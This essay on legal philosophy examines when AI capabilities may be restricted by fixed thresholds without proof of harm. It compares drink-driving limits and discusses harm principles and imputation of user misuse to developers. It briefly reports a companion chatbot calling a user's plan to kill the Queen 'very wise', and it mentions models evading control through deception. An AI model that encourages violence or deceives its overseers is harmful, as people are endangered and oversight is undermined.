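# When Dangerous AI Capabilities Should Be Restricted Without Proof of Likely Harm

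## What it means to restrict AI without proving likely harm

Some laws and proposed laws on advanced artificial intelligence apply to any system that meets a fixed criterion, such as being trained with more than a set amount of computation, showing a dangerous capability in tests, or involving an act that lawmakers have listed. Whoever enforces such a rule has to show only that the system met the criterion, not that this particular system would probably have hurt anyone.

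Rules that restrict conduct without proof of likely harm are much older than AI. In England, driving with too much alcohol in the blood is an offence even if the person drives faultlessly, and keeping a gun without the required licence is an offence even if the person is as careful as any licensed owner. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about when such rules are fair. Much of that argument also applies to AI, because the main difficulty is still that the rules catch some people who did nothing dangerous.

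Most of the AI proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term for models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples included enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to be taken before anyone knows whether a model has such a capability. They did not think that any model in use in 2023 had one. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. Much of the appeal of a fixed threshold is that an inspector can check it by counting arithmetic operations or running a test,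 whereas she has no way to measure whether a model "could be dangerous".

### The ladder of offences

Criminal law can step in at several points between a risky act and an injury, and drink-driving law covers nearly all of them. The earlier the law steps in, the less the prosecutor has to prove.

The most demanding requirement is proof that harm has already happened. In England, for example, a driver who kills someone by careless driving while under the influence of drink or drugs faces a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, according to the road-safety charity Brake. The prosecutor has to connect the driving to a death.

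A less demanding kind of offence requires danger to a person or property, but not actual harm. Section 315c of the German Criminal Code, for example, covers people who drive when alcohol has left them unable to do so safely and who thereby endanger another person's life or limb, or someone else's valuable property. The maximum sentence is five years. German theorists call this concrete endangerment because a particular person or thing must have been in danger, such as a cyclist whom the car missed by a few centimetres.

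If the same unfit driver is on an empty road, with no cyclist, section 316 of the same code applies and the maximum sentence drops to one year. Section 316 is an offence of abstract endangerment, which means that it forbids a type of conduct because it is generally dangerous, and the prosecutor need not prove that it put anyone at risk. The four-year difference between the maximum sentences is a fair measure of how much weight German law gives to that additional fact. Two philosophers of criminal law, Duff and Marshall (2015), present the two sections side by side in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*.

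The driver on the empty road still did something dangerous, as another of Duff and Marshall's examples helps to show. A man takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If a car is coming, he creates a risk for the other driver. If the road is clear he endangers nobody, but he did not know that it was clear, so he took a risk of endangering someone. English law would convict him of dangerous driving either way. ("Dangerous" here means that the risk is one it is normally unreasonable to run. All driving carries some risk, and so does releasing any useful AI model.)

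The last step down is easiest to see in England, which has two drink-driving offences. Section 4 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* makes it a crime to drive while unfit through drink or drugs, and a person is unfit if his "ability to drive properly is for the time being impaired". The court therefore needs evidence about the particular driver, such as weaving or slurred speech. Section 5 requires no evidence of impairment. It makes it a crime to drive with more than the prescribed limit of alcohol in one's breath, blood or urine, and a driver who could prove that she was driving well would still be guilty. This is a per se limit, a rule that a person breaks by crossing a stated line, without anyone having to show that the particular case was dangerous.

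Biology does not settle where a legal limit should go, so somebody has to choose. The Sentencing Council's *Drink driving*, a guide from the body that writes sentencing guidelines for English courts, gives the limit as 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and notes that Scotland's is lower. Scotland's limit is 50, and in January 2026 the British government planned to lower the limit in England and Wales to match, as the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Road Safety Strategy plans to reduce drink-drive limit* (2026) reported. Under the current limits, a driver with 60 milligrams is breaking the law in Gretna, Scotland, but not a few miles south in Carlisle, England, even though their reflexes are the same in both places. Section 5A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* even lets ministers set the limit for a drug at zero, with a defence for people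 who took a medicine as prescribed.

Many drivers over an alcohol limit are impaired. Others are not but cannot know that, like the man at the blind corner. A few know, perhaps from tests, that they are fit to drive after drinking that much. These last drivers endanger no one, so Duff and Marshall object to the common practice of classifying per se limits as "abstract endangerment", which implies that such drivers endanger people in some weaker sense. The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to keep the two terms distinct.

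An equivalent ladder for AI would look something like this. The entries for developers are illustrations and do not describe existing offences.

| Rung | What the prosecutor proves about a driver | What the prosecutor would prove about an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm caused | Careless driving under the influence killed someone | The company's model contributed to a death, and the company was at fault |
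| Concrete endangerment | An unfit driver put a particular person or piece of property in danger | Releasing the model put particular people in danger |
| Abstract endangerment | The driver was unfit to drive | The model was unsafe to release |
| Per se limit | The driver's blood alcohol exceeded the limit | The training run exceeded a stated amount of computation, or the model passed a stated test of dangerous ability |

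The upper rungs are hard to use against AI developers, for two reasons described in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, Sachoulidou's (2024) survey of the legal scholarship. Many people and departments design, train, sell and monitor a system, so it can be hard to single out the mistake that mattered. The system may also behave in ways its designers could not have foreseen, which weakens or breaks the causal link between their conduct and the result. Sachoulidou identified two main responses among legal scholars. One relies on a doctrine of permissible risk, under which the law tolerates certain risks for the sake of an activity's benefits. The other is to create new endangerment offences.

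*The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers whether existing endangerment offences would be enough for prosecutors in the United States, and reports that several better-informed people were pessimistic. By this account, American law is good at preventing rough repeats of what has killed people before, but does not readily act on speculation about what might kill people next. This is informal opinion and should be weighed accordingly, but the post's one prosecution-like example is consistent with it. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT in plotting a university shooting, after two people had died.

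### Attacks and endangerments

The ladder rests on a distinction between two kinds of wrong, which Duff set out in *Criminalizing Endangerment* ten years before the article with Marshall. An attack is an act or omission that the agent intends to do harm. It need not involve hatred. A contract killer may feel nothing about his victim, but he still aims at the victim's death, and Duff calls this practical hostility. An endangerment creates a significant risk of harm that the agent does not intend. A risk is "significant" if it is a reason to hold back or take precautions. Culpable endangerment is wrong because the agent lacks proper concern for the people at risk.

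Duff tells them apart by considering cases where no harm follows. A gunman who misses has failed at what he was doing, but a reckless driver who gets home without hitting anybody has not failed at anything and may well be relieved.

By this test, AI development normally counts as endangerment. A company that trains a frontier model wants a product, a scientific result, or a lead over its rivals. Its project can go well without anyone using the model to make a pathogen and without the model escaping its operators' control, so a catastrophe would be a side effect. This is true even of a developer who privately thinks the chance of disaster is considerable, because being aware of a risk is different from intending the harm. Critics who describe AI developers as would-be killers are therefore using the wrong category, but developers can't rebut a charge of endangerment by pointing to their good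 intentions, because people with good intentions can still endanger others.

One exception is someone who builds a model in order to hurt people, because that person is preparing an attack. For a related reason, Anderljung and colleagues' definition of frontier AI excludes narrow models that optimise for the toxicity of compounds or the virulence of pathogens. They argue that such models could lead to harm that their makers intend or at least foresee, and that more targeted laws suit them better.

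The classification matters in practice because English and American law cover failed attacks through the general law of attempts. As Duff explains, neither has a general offence for endangerment that ends without harm. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state law, comes closest with its offence of reckless endangerment, which covers risks of death or serious injury. English law punishes only particular forms of endangerment specified by Parliament. A legislature that wants to punish risky AI development before anyone gets hurt therefore cannot rely on the general law, and in England it would have to write the offence itself.

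### Three kinds of line

If the offence is to be a per se limit, it needs a line. Three kinds dominate the discussion of AI.

A compute trigger applies once training a model has used more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a very large amount of computation as an initial test for potentially dangerous models. They suggested refining the test later because better data and algorithms also make models more capable.

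A capability threshold applies once tests show that a model can perform a specified dangerous task, such as guiding a non-expert through the synthesis of a chemical weapon.

A banned behaviour is an act by an AI system, or a use of one, that the law forbids in itself, regardless of the system's size or general ability. The clearest example is generating sexual images of children.

The amount of computation, a model's capabilities and its behaviour can each serve as a proxy for danger, roughly as blood alcohol does for bad driving, but some are more direct than others. The amount of computation is evidence of what a model may be able to do, which is in turn evidence of the harm it may cause. A banned behaviour can be very close to the harm, or can be the harm itself.

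### Three strengths of rule

What kind of threshold to set and what happens when someone crosses it are separate choices. In public debates about AI, people regularly confuse the two, so a proposal to make companies report large training runs draws objections that would fit a ban on those runs.

Under the mildest rule, crossing the line triggers duties. Many countries, for example, require regular safety checks for cars above a certain age, and keeping an old car is legal as long as the owner has it checked. For AI, the duties might be to register a training run, assess the model's risks before release, or let outside experts examine it, all of which Anderljung and colleagues proposed. The penalty for neglecting such a duty may be severe, even criminal, but a developer who crosses the line and does what the law requires has broken no rule.

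A stronger rule forbids developers from crossing the line, whatever paperwork they complete. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, a draft from a campaign group, would prohibit artificial superintelligence in the United Kingdom and restrict its "precursors", or prohibit them where appropriate. The state might enforce such a rule by refusing a licence, ordering the developer to stop, or imposing a fine.

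The strongest kind of rule makes it a crime to cross the line it sets. In Britain, section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing made or adapted for creating sexual abuse images of children. The section was not yet in force in mid-2026. Under its wording, a person who has such a tool commits the offence even if the tool has never produced an image. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison.

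The House of Lords and the government disagreed about how strictly the same legislation should treat the makers of harmful chatbots. On 18 March 2026 the Lords approved amendments that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to bring AI services under the regulatory duties of the Online Safety Act 2023, according to *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, a briefing by the law firm RPC. The final legislation allows the government to extend those duties to AI services, according to *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. It also creates criminal offences covering tools that generate abuse images or purported intimate images.

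For any given line, each step up in strength needs more justification than the one before. If a line that triggers duties catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money and perhaps has to disclose things it would rather keep private. That needs a defence, though often a modest one will do. If a line that forbids catches the same model, nobody gets to build or use it, and whatever good it would have done is lost. The case that the line tracks real danger has to be correspondingly better. (Between different lines the comparison can come out the other way. A crime of possessing an abuse-image generator costs legitimate developers very little, while a licensing duty on every large model could cost them a great deal.)

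Making it a crime to cross a limit adds condemnation. Duff and Marshall argue that a rule like the drink-driving limit must be justified first as regulation and only then as criminal law, even if Parliament enacts both in a single clause. Regulating conduct doesn't imply that it is wrong. We make people carry licences and have their cars tested because the system works better that way. A conviction, however, tells the offender and everyone else that she did wrong, so a legislature must be able to say what the wrong was. Duff and Marshall answer that a driver who is over the limit but drives safely still does wrong, because she breaks a reasonable rule that she has a duty to obey for the sake of everyone's safety.

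The line between forbidding and criminalising an act is not always clear. Some theorists treat Germany's large class of regulatory offences, the *Ordnungswidrigkeiten*, as outside criminal law, while others treat them as its mildest part. The Model Penal Code includes "violations" alongside crimes, though they carry fines or other civil penalties and do not count as crimes. Drafters also gain little by renaming an offence, because the European Court of Human Rights does not treat a state's own label as decisive when it determines whether someone faces a criminal charge.

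### The questions to put to a proposed limit

Anyone who drafts or judges a limit of this kind has to answer five questions in order, because a bad enough answer to an early one makes the later ones irrelevant.

1. Reason. What harm would the limit prevent, and is preventing it a good enough reason to prohibit conduct that may itself be harmless? Two different principles about harm compete to answer this.
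2. Imputation. Harm from AI will often arrive through somebody else's decision, such as a criminal's decision to misuse a model. Is it fair to charge the developer with that harm?
3. Proof. Could a court or regulator assess each system on its own facts instead? If it could do so reliably and in time, the fixed line loses most of its point. Drink-driving offers decades of evidence on what changes when a legislature stops asking whether each driver was impaired.
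4. Breadth. How many harmless systems would the line catch, and could a better line or a system of exemptions let them through without also letting through the dangerous ones?
5. Penalty. What may the state do to a person when all it has proved is that she crossed the line, and what must she have known or neglected before it may do so? A driver convicted under section 5 has been shown to be over the limit and nothing else, and Duff and Marshall conclude that her sentence should not assume she was unfit to drive.

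## Finding a reason to prohibit conduct that may be harmless

Most arguments about what the law may forbid start from the harm principle. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of it in *On Liberty* (1859): the "only purpose" for which society may use power over people against their will is to prevent harm to others. Duff and Marshall point out that Mill changed the principle when he restated it later in the same paragraph, writing that the conduct society wants to deter must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else".

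Mill's first statement is about what a law achieves, whereas the restatement is about what the lawbreaker does. The difference hardly matters for murder, but it matters a great deal for a drink-driving limit, because punishing a driver who was over the limit but endangered nobody may still help prevent crashes by other drivers.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote the standard modern treatment of the subject, in four volumes. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he says that the need to prevent harm to others is always a relevant reason for a criminal law, though other reasons may outweigh it. Mill had thought it the only good reason for coercion, but Feinberg also accepted the prevention of serious offence. He counted a setback to a person's interests as harm only if it also violated her rights. A translator who loses her clients to a language model has had her interests set back, but on most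 views nobody has violated her rights, so her loss would not count as harm.

### Weighing the harm

Feinberg thought the harm principle alone was too vague to help legislators weigh harms that are small or only moderately probable, so he added a set of "mediating maxims". Two legal theorists in the same tradition, Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, arranged the weighing into steps, according to Ferzan's *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013), a review of their book. The legislator first considers the gravity and likelihood of the harm, and the case for a ban grows with both. She weighs these against the social value of the conduct and the extent to which a ban would interfere with people's choices. She then checks whether the ban would infringe certain rights, such as privacy or free expression, which would rule it out whatever the balance. Feinberg's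 own formula also requires that no other means would be equally effective without doing more damage to other values.

The harm that people fear from frontier AI is so grave that even a small probability of it could be enough to justify restrictions. Suppose that releasing some model had a one in 100,000 chance of causing an epidemic that killed ten million people. The expected number of deaths would be 100, which would justify a good deal of regulation. But if the chance were one in ten billion, the expected number would be a thousandth of a death. When nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, people who weigh expected harms will disagree about the law as much as they disagree about the risk.

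Even with better numbers, the steps would not settle whether the legislator should weigh a single trip or all driving over the limit. There is plenty of harm to weigh in all such driving, but almost none in one trip by a driver who has tested herself and knows that she drives well after two glasses of wine.

### Two harm principles

Duff and Marshall argue that people who speak of "the" harm principle conflate two principles. Under the Harmful Conduct Principle, there is good reason to criminalise conduct that wrongfully causes harm to others or creates a danger of it. Under the Harm Prevention Principle, there is good reason to regulate conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm to others, even if some of that conduct is harmless. Each principle gives a legislature a reason to act, but the law's costs or the existence of a better alternative may defeat that reason.

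The word "wrongfully" reflects the wrongfulness constraint, the requirement that only wrongful conduct be made criminal. Because a conviction condemns, a state that convicts people who have done nothing wrong lies about them, which Simester and von Hirsch compare to defamation. Under the Harmful Conduct Principle, the wrong must also come from the harm or the danger. If a driver endangered others, an unrelated wrong, such as breaking a promise to her sister, would not satisfy this requirement.

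This principle fails for a driver who is over the limit but knows that she is fit to drive, since her driving is not dangerous. Other drinkers may crash, but their crashes are not her doing unless her example encouraged them. A legislature could try to keep the principle by defining the offence as driving while unfit and presuming that everyone over the limit is unfit. But the principle would then require letting her rebut the presumption with evidence about herself, and the limit would no longer be a per se limit. The legislature could instead admit that convicting her is unjust but say that preventing drunken crashes is urgent enough to excuse it. That is at least candid, but it gives up on showing that the law is fair to her.

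### The indirect route

Duff and Marshall think the law can be fair to a person whose conduct may be harmless if the legislature creates the criminal offence indirectly, through a regulation. They base their argument on ordinary traffic law.

The argument begins with citizens' collective aim of having the state reduce road deaths. That aim covers accidents that are nobody's fault, because people have just as much interest in being protected from those as from wrongful harm. This matters for AI because a model might do great damage through a failure that no one culpably caused.

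The state then needs a means. Duff and Marshall imagine it starting, naively, with public appeals to drive carefully. Some drivers would not listen, and conscientious ones would not know how much they could safely drink. Turning the appeals into a legal duty of care would deal with the drivers who don't listen but would leave everybody else just as uncertain. Official guidelines on speed and alcohol would remove some of the uncertainty, except that drivers tend to overrate their own skill and would decide that the guidelines were for other people. So the state ends up with fixed limits. It cannot add "unless you can safely exceed them", because the overconfident would be the first to rely on the exception. (It might let safe drivers earn an exemption by passing a test, but a driver who skipped the test would still be breaking a rule without endangering anyone.)

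The regulation must also be one that the state can reasonably ask people to accept, including people who do not need it. Duff and Marshall point out that the state can tell most drivers that the limit keeps their own driving safe, but it has to tell the exceptional driver to obey so that a system that keeps other drivers safe can work. This burdens her for other people's benefit, so the state may require it only if the burden is not too heavy.

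If the regulation passes both tests, citizens have a civic duty to obey it. Duff and Marshall base this duty on the claim that people should comply with rules that serve the common good without burdening them unreasonably, which is a weaker claim than a general duty to obey the law. They leave open whether the duty comes from fairness, membership of a political community or some kind of social contract. They say that anyone but an anarchist can accept such a duty.

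A driver who breaks the limit therefore commits a public wrong, because she owes the duty to her fellow citizens. That satisfies the wrongfulness constraint and gives the legislature a reason to make the breach a crime, though not a conclusive one, since a regulatory penalty might serve better. The argument is not circular, because the regulation makes the breach wrong and the criminal offence is a response to that wrong.

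### A laboratory with a safe model

Suppose a law forbids training a model with more than a stated amount of computation. A laboratory trains one anyway, and the model turns out to be harmless. The Harmful Conduct Principle may directly give a reason to punish the laboratory, depending on what the laboratory knew.

A laboratory that builds a general-purpose model without being able to tell what the model will be able to do takes a risk, like the man at the blind corner. The direct route may therefore cover more cases for AI than for alcohol. A driver can find out beforehand how two glasses of wine affect her, but a laboratory cannot test a model that does not exist yet, although it can make predictions from smaller ones. Many developers of harmless models would therefore be taking a risk. The legislature would still have to show that the risk was *unreasonable*, which is the point people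 disagree about.

Suppose the laboratory trained its model only on atmospheric measurements, to forecast the weather, and the model was large enough to cross the line. The laboratory knew, as surely as anyone knows such things, that the model would not help anyone make a pathogen. The laboratory is like the driver who knows she is fit to drive, and the direct route gives no reason to punish it.

The first step of the indirect route is easy, because nearly everyone wants to prevent disasters caused by AI. Edwards's argument about speeding in *Harm Principles* supports the next step, that a fixed line is an efficient means to that aim. Novice drivers who think they are experts will not change their habits because of a law against dangerous driving, since they believe their driving is safe. But they do know whether they are driving at 50 miles an hour or 30. Similarly, every laboratory may sincerely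 believe that its own model is safe, but none can sincerely believe that it used a tenth of the computation it did.

The comparison with driving is difficult because a ban on a model imposes a heavier burden than an alcohol limit. A driver who obeys the limit gives up some wine or pays for a taxi, whereas a laboratory that obeys the ban gives up the whole model, and everyone who would have used its forecasts loses them. Duff and Marshall mostly discuss light burdens, such as tests, licences and insurance, and their conclusion depends on the burdens being light. A duty to register large training runs would be fairly easy to justify. A ban that covered weather models would probably be unjustified, because the legislature could easily exclude them. A ban on very large *general-purpose* models might be justified if the danger were great enough and milder rules would not contain it. In that case,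 a laboratory that broke the ban would do wrong even if it could somehow prove that its model was safe, although the wrong would be breaking the rule, not endangering the public.

### When everyone can claim harm

Both principles depend on claims about harm, and such claims are easy to make. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, gives an example from Chicago, where fourteen neighbourhoods voted in November 1998 to close their bars and liquor stores. A few decades earlier the campaigners might have said that drinking was immoral, but now the mayor talked about home values, children and the elderly. Harcourt found the same change in debates over pornography, prostitution and drugs. Liberals had once used the harm principle to keep the law away from private morals, by asking conservatives to say who was being hurt, and conservatives had since found answers. When both sides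 can point to some harm, they have to argue about which harms are worse, and Harcourt says the principle gives no guidance on that. Feinberg had conceded much the same. He thought that legislators comparing serious harms must in the end rely on "fallible judgment rather than spurious formulas".

Both sides in a debate over banning an AI capability can claim to be preventing harm. Supporters of a ban can point to a possible pandemic, and opponents can point to patients who will die waiting for drugs that a more capable model would have found. Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, argues for abandoning the harm principle entirely because it lets advocates gain a rhetorical advantage they have not earned.

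Harcourt's criticism is damaging if a harm principle is meant to screen out bad laws. Duff and Marshall instead use their principles to identify reasons for a law, and they doubt that any version that works as a screen is persuasive. If nearly everyone can produce a reason, then bad laws have to be screened out by the tests of efficiency, burden and wrongfulness. This seems to be an adequate reply, but it implies that a legislator who has shown only that a ban on large models would prevent some harm has shown very little.

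Edwards, by contrast, defends one harm principle as a real limit on the law. He first shows how many such principles there are. A harm principle may state a condition that every criminal law must meet, or only one of several possible grounds for such a law. It may treat harm as a positive reason for the law, or merely as removing an objection to it. It may concern whether the law prevents harm, whether the conduct is harmful, or whether the lawmakers are *trying* to prevent harm. And it may cover only harm to others, or also harm to the person who acts. Together, these options produce the 24 harm principles that Duff and Marshall count in Edwards's article.

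Edwards defends a harm principle under which a state may criminalise conduct only if doing so will probably prevent harm. Critics have called this far too weak, since even a ban on picking daisies would presumably prevent the occasional back injury or allergic reaction. One critic imagines a society whose members are so upset by seeing people drink carrot juice that a ban would spare them real suffering. Edwards replies that the principle needs two further conditions. First, the legislature must compare the criminal law with every other way of preventing the harm, and may not use it if an alternative, such as an advertising campaign, would be morally better overall. Second, the harm the law does must be in proportion to the harm it prevents.

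That second comparison takes more than subtracting one amount of harm from another. Edwards describes criminal law as a clumsy tool, because those who use it cannot control whom it hurts. Prison damages families, a failed prosecution can still ruin a reputation, and cautious people give up lawful activities that are close to forbidden ones. The state inflicts some of this suffering deliberately, so that suffering may count for more than an equal amount of harm that the state fails to prevent. In AI, small developers who cannot afford a lawyer to tell them exactly what is allowed would give up lawful work by staying well below a compute limit. An advocate of a criminal ban would have to count those losses and explain why compulsory testing or licensing would not be enough.

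### Does the safe lawbreaker do wrong?

Even a law that prevents a great deal of harm may treat someone who breaks it safely badly. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, two British scholars of criminal justice, object that when the state punishes one person so that others will not cause harm, it uses that person merely as a means to other people's ends. Edwards answers that using people as a means is not always objectionable. A traveller uses a ticket-seller to get a ticket, and wrongs him only by treating him as nothing more than a means. Lawmakers who criminalise conduct to prevent harm, but only when the conduct is also wrong and those who engage in it deserve punishment, respect a limit that protects those people. This answer is a good one if the safe lawbreaker has done wrong, but Ferzan doubts that he has.

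Ferzan argues that the spread of preventive crimes has stretched the harm principle to its limit. Some of these offences concern things that another person might later misuse, which raises the separate question of when the maker or supplier is responsible for the later harm. Others are over-inclusive rules, which prohibit some harmless conduct along with the harmful. Ferzan asks, for example, why the racing champion Mario Andretti must obey a speed limit of 55 miles an hour.

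Simester and von Hirsch offer four reasons to prohibit conduct that may be harmless, and Ferzan objects to each. First, they say that a legislature must choose between catching too many people and catching too few. But a lower standard of proof would also convict more guilty people, and we do not accept that as a reason to convict innocent ones. Second, they say that people misjudge what is safe. People do misjudge it, but that does not mean the state must punish somebody who judged correctly. Third, they say that a driver who exempts himself from a rule that benefits everyone is selfish, which assumes that the rule ought to apply to him. Fourth, they say that drivers rely on one another to keep to the limit, so speeding becomes dangerous because the limit exists. Ferzan replies that this applies to only some rules, and that where it does, the state should punish drivers for creating the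 danger rather than for speeding.

Ferzan also objects that the offence's label does not match the supposed wrong. Duff had earlier suggested that people who break the law safely show a kind of arrogance towards their fellow citizens. That may be true, but a driver who does so is charged with speeding. Duff and Marshall's later account largely avoids this difficulty because the court convicts the driver of breaking a regulation, which she did. For the same reason, they would not let her plead that she knew she was safe, since she is not charged with driving dangerously.

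Their account does not settle whether every safe breach is wrong, and Ferzan has the better examples on this question. In one, a driver stops at a red light at noon, can see for miles in every direction, and goes through. It is hard to say whom he has wronged. For such cases, the American Model Penal Code has a section under which courts dismiss a prosecution if the conduct did not actually cause or threaten the harm that the law was meant to prevent. But if courts used it for every driver who could drive safely over the alcohol limit, they would be back to judging each driver's fitness instead of applying a fixed limit.

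Ferzan allows that a driver who does 100 miles an hour among other cars may do wrong even if he is in full control, because he weakens the speed limit for everyone who sees him. A frontier laboratory that openly crosses a legal line seems much more like him than like the driver at the red light. Its rivals are watching, cannot confirm that its model is safe, and have commercial reasons to follow. If that is right, the duty to obey may be easier to defend for AI developers than for motorists. The argument is much weaker for an academic group whose project no competitor would want to copy.

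### Badly designed rules

Duff and Marshall acknowledge that their argument so far has assumed a sensible regulation, and that governments also make rules that are well meant but misguided, that serve political advantage, or that are incompetent or corrupt. They claim a duty to obey only for rules that are well designed to prevent harm and not unreasonably burdensome. They leave what citizens should do about other rules to theories of political obligation.

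This matters because every later step in the indirect route depends on the quality of the regulation. If a compute limit prevents no harm, perhaps because developers have learned to build equally dangerous models with much less computation, then nobody has this kind of duty to obey it. Crossing the limit is then not a wrong of the kind they describe, and they have given no reason to make it a crime. A legislature that relies on the indirect route must therefore keep checking that the rule still prevents harm, which it doesn't need to do for a law against murder.

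A laboratory with a billion dollars at stake is a poor judge of whether a rule is badly designed. If each developer could ignore any limit it considered foolish, the limit would be no more useful than an appeal to drive carefully. A developer might complain that the rule catches its own harmless model. Under Duff and Marshall's argument, the developer must still obey, because every fixed line catches somebody who is safe and the duty survives as long as the burden is reasonable. A developer might instead complain that the rule protects nobody, or that a much lighter one would protect people just as well. This second complaint challenges the basis of the duty, but judging it requires evidence about the whole industry, which a regulator or a legislative committee is better placed to assess than the company that wants to start a training run. Developers would have a stronger reason to obey in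 the meantime if the law gave them somewhere to bring such evidence and required the government to answer it.

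## Deciding whether later harm can be charged to the developer

A laboratory may train a model in March, sell access to it in June, and learn in December that a stranger used it to plan a fraud. The fraud happened only because someone else chose to commit it. Von Hirsch, in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996), called such harms "remote" because they result from the original conduct only if something else also happens. Under the requirement of fair imputation, a legislature that forbids the original conduct because of these harms needs a reason beyond their likelihood to hold the first person responsible for them.

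The requirement also answers Harcourt's complaint that anyone can now claim harm. In *Harm and Wrongdoing in Criminalisation Theory*, von Hirsch (2014) objected that Harcourt had not considered a harm principle combined with limits on imputation. Even if campaigners can trace a path from a liquor store to a burglary, the shopkeeper is not necessarily responsible for the burglary.

### A gun in a car and rubbish in a river

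One of von Hirsch's kinds of remote harm is the danger that drink-driving limits are meant to reduce, though they also restrict some drivers who are safe. In the other kinds, the harm depends on what other people do.

Duff and Marshall illustrate "intervening choices" with a woman who leaves her gun and ammunition in her car, where someone might break in, take the gun and shoot somebody. They illustrate "accumulative harm" with a man who throws his rubbish into a river. His rubbish alone makes nobody ill, but if enough people do the same, the water becomes a threat to health.

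The thief can only use the gun because its owner left it there, whereas the other townspeople will dump their rubbish whatever the man does. But the man's rubbish is in the water, so he contributes directly to any illness, however slightly, while the gun's owner contributes only through the thief.

### Answering for another person's crime

Simester and von Hirsch hold that a liberal state must treat people as separate individuals, each responsible for their own actions. As Ferzan explains, they would hold one person responsible for another's crime only if she had some "normative involvement" in it, meaning roughly that her conduct endorsed or supported the other person's choice. Urging someone to commit a crime or advising him how to do it counts as normative involvement, but merely doing something that others may copy does not.

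For products, they look at the core function. Cars have legitimate uses, so a dealer who sells one expresses no support for running people over. They think military flamethrowers have no such uses, so a supplier is involved in what the buyer does with one. In borderline cases, they would also require proof that the supplier intended a criminal use. Outside those cases, von Hirsch says, a person's responsibility for later harm depends on how much support her conduct gives to the harmful choice. She need not intend the harm or even be aware of it.

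*The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms* (Baker, 2007) sets a stricter test, drawn from the law on accomplices. A person is responsible for another's crime only if they knowingly assist it, intentionally encourage it, or underwrite it. Baker was arguing against the "broken windows" theory of policing, which holds that people who beg quietly in the street signal to criminals that nobody is watching the area. Banning begging for that reason punishes beggars for what criminals infer from their presence.

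Baker would let the state override this fairness requirement only when necessary to prevent extraordinarily grave harm, and did not think street crime was grave enough. An engineered pandemic surely would be grave enough. But a developer convicted on this basis would have a legitimate grievance, because the state would be conceding that it could not fairly charge her with the harm.

Ferzan thinks that even Simester and von Hirsch let too many people off. In one example she borrows from the philosopher Michael Moore, a person sends a jogger across Central Park at night to buy cigarettes. The sender neither wants a mugging nor helps a mugger, but he has no good reason to expose the jogger to that risk. Ferzan would ask whether he took an unjustified risk, including any risk that comes from other people's choices. She admits that this moves the problem rather than solving it, since somebody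 still has to say which risks are justified.

Duff and Marshall reach a similar position by thinking about citizenship. Citizens may have a duty to consider at least some of the ways their conduct makes it easier for others to do harm. A gun owner who ignored that duty would be answerable for taking the risk and, in part, for any shooting that resulted. Because people would disagree about how far the duty extends, a prudent legislature writes specific rules about who may own a gun and where to keep it, as it does for drink-driving.

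If a safe owner breaks one of those rules, the state can justify punishing her only by the indirect route. So a limit on AI can still be justified even if it is unfair to charge developers with the later harm, but in that case the state may not treat a developer who breaks the limit as partly guilty of someone else's attack.

### When a user misuses the model

Under English criminal law, a developer whose customer commits a crime has not caused that crime. In the leading case, *Kennedy (No 2)*, a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another person, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the user had made a free, deliberate and informed choice. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, argues that this rule is a moral one and not a finding about how the world works. It rests on the principle that nobody should be able,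 by his own deliberate choice, to make another person guilty of a crime.

Civil law is less protective of the person who acted first. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that American courts increasingly let a third party's misuse shield a defendant only if it was unforeseeable. AI companies that have publicly warned about misuse may find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen it. Still, courts have sometimes protected gun manufacturers from claims about foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI.

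*Kennedy* does not settle what a legislature may forbid. Supplying heroin is a crime whether or not the buyer dies, and a per se limit on AI would similarly require no proof that the developer caused any harm. But the legislature still needs a reason to hold the developer responsible for what users do.

Simester and von Hirsch's product test is clear at the extremes. An image generator built to produce sexual abuse images of children is like the flamethrower, and an ordinary translation model is like the car. A general-purpose model that can also guide a beginner through making a nerve agent is more like a car with a flamethrower in the boot. Its developer can truthfully say that most customers want it only for other purposes. But if she could have removed the dangerous capability without spoiling the rest of the model, she needs a separate justification for leaving it in.

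Advice is harder to classify, because a chatbot can give advice that nobody at the company has seen. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that this was "very wise". Police later caught him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. Krook thinks a human who had written the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English law requires very little encouragement. Judges have said that it is enough to reply "oh goody" to a man who announces that he is going to kill your wife.

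The chatbot has no guilty mind, however, and Krook's account does not suggest that anyone at the company knew of the conversation. The company would therefore not be answerable under Baker's test. It might be under von Hirsch's, which doesn't require awareness, if it had designed the chatbot to agree with whatever users proposed.

### Marginal uplift

Developers often reply that a criminal could have committed the crime without their model. Marginal uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. The invented figures below illustrate the idea for a case in which 1,000 people a year try to break into hospital computer systems.

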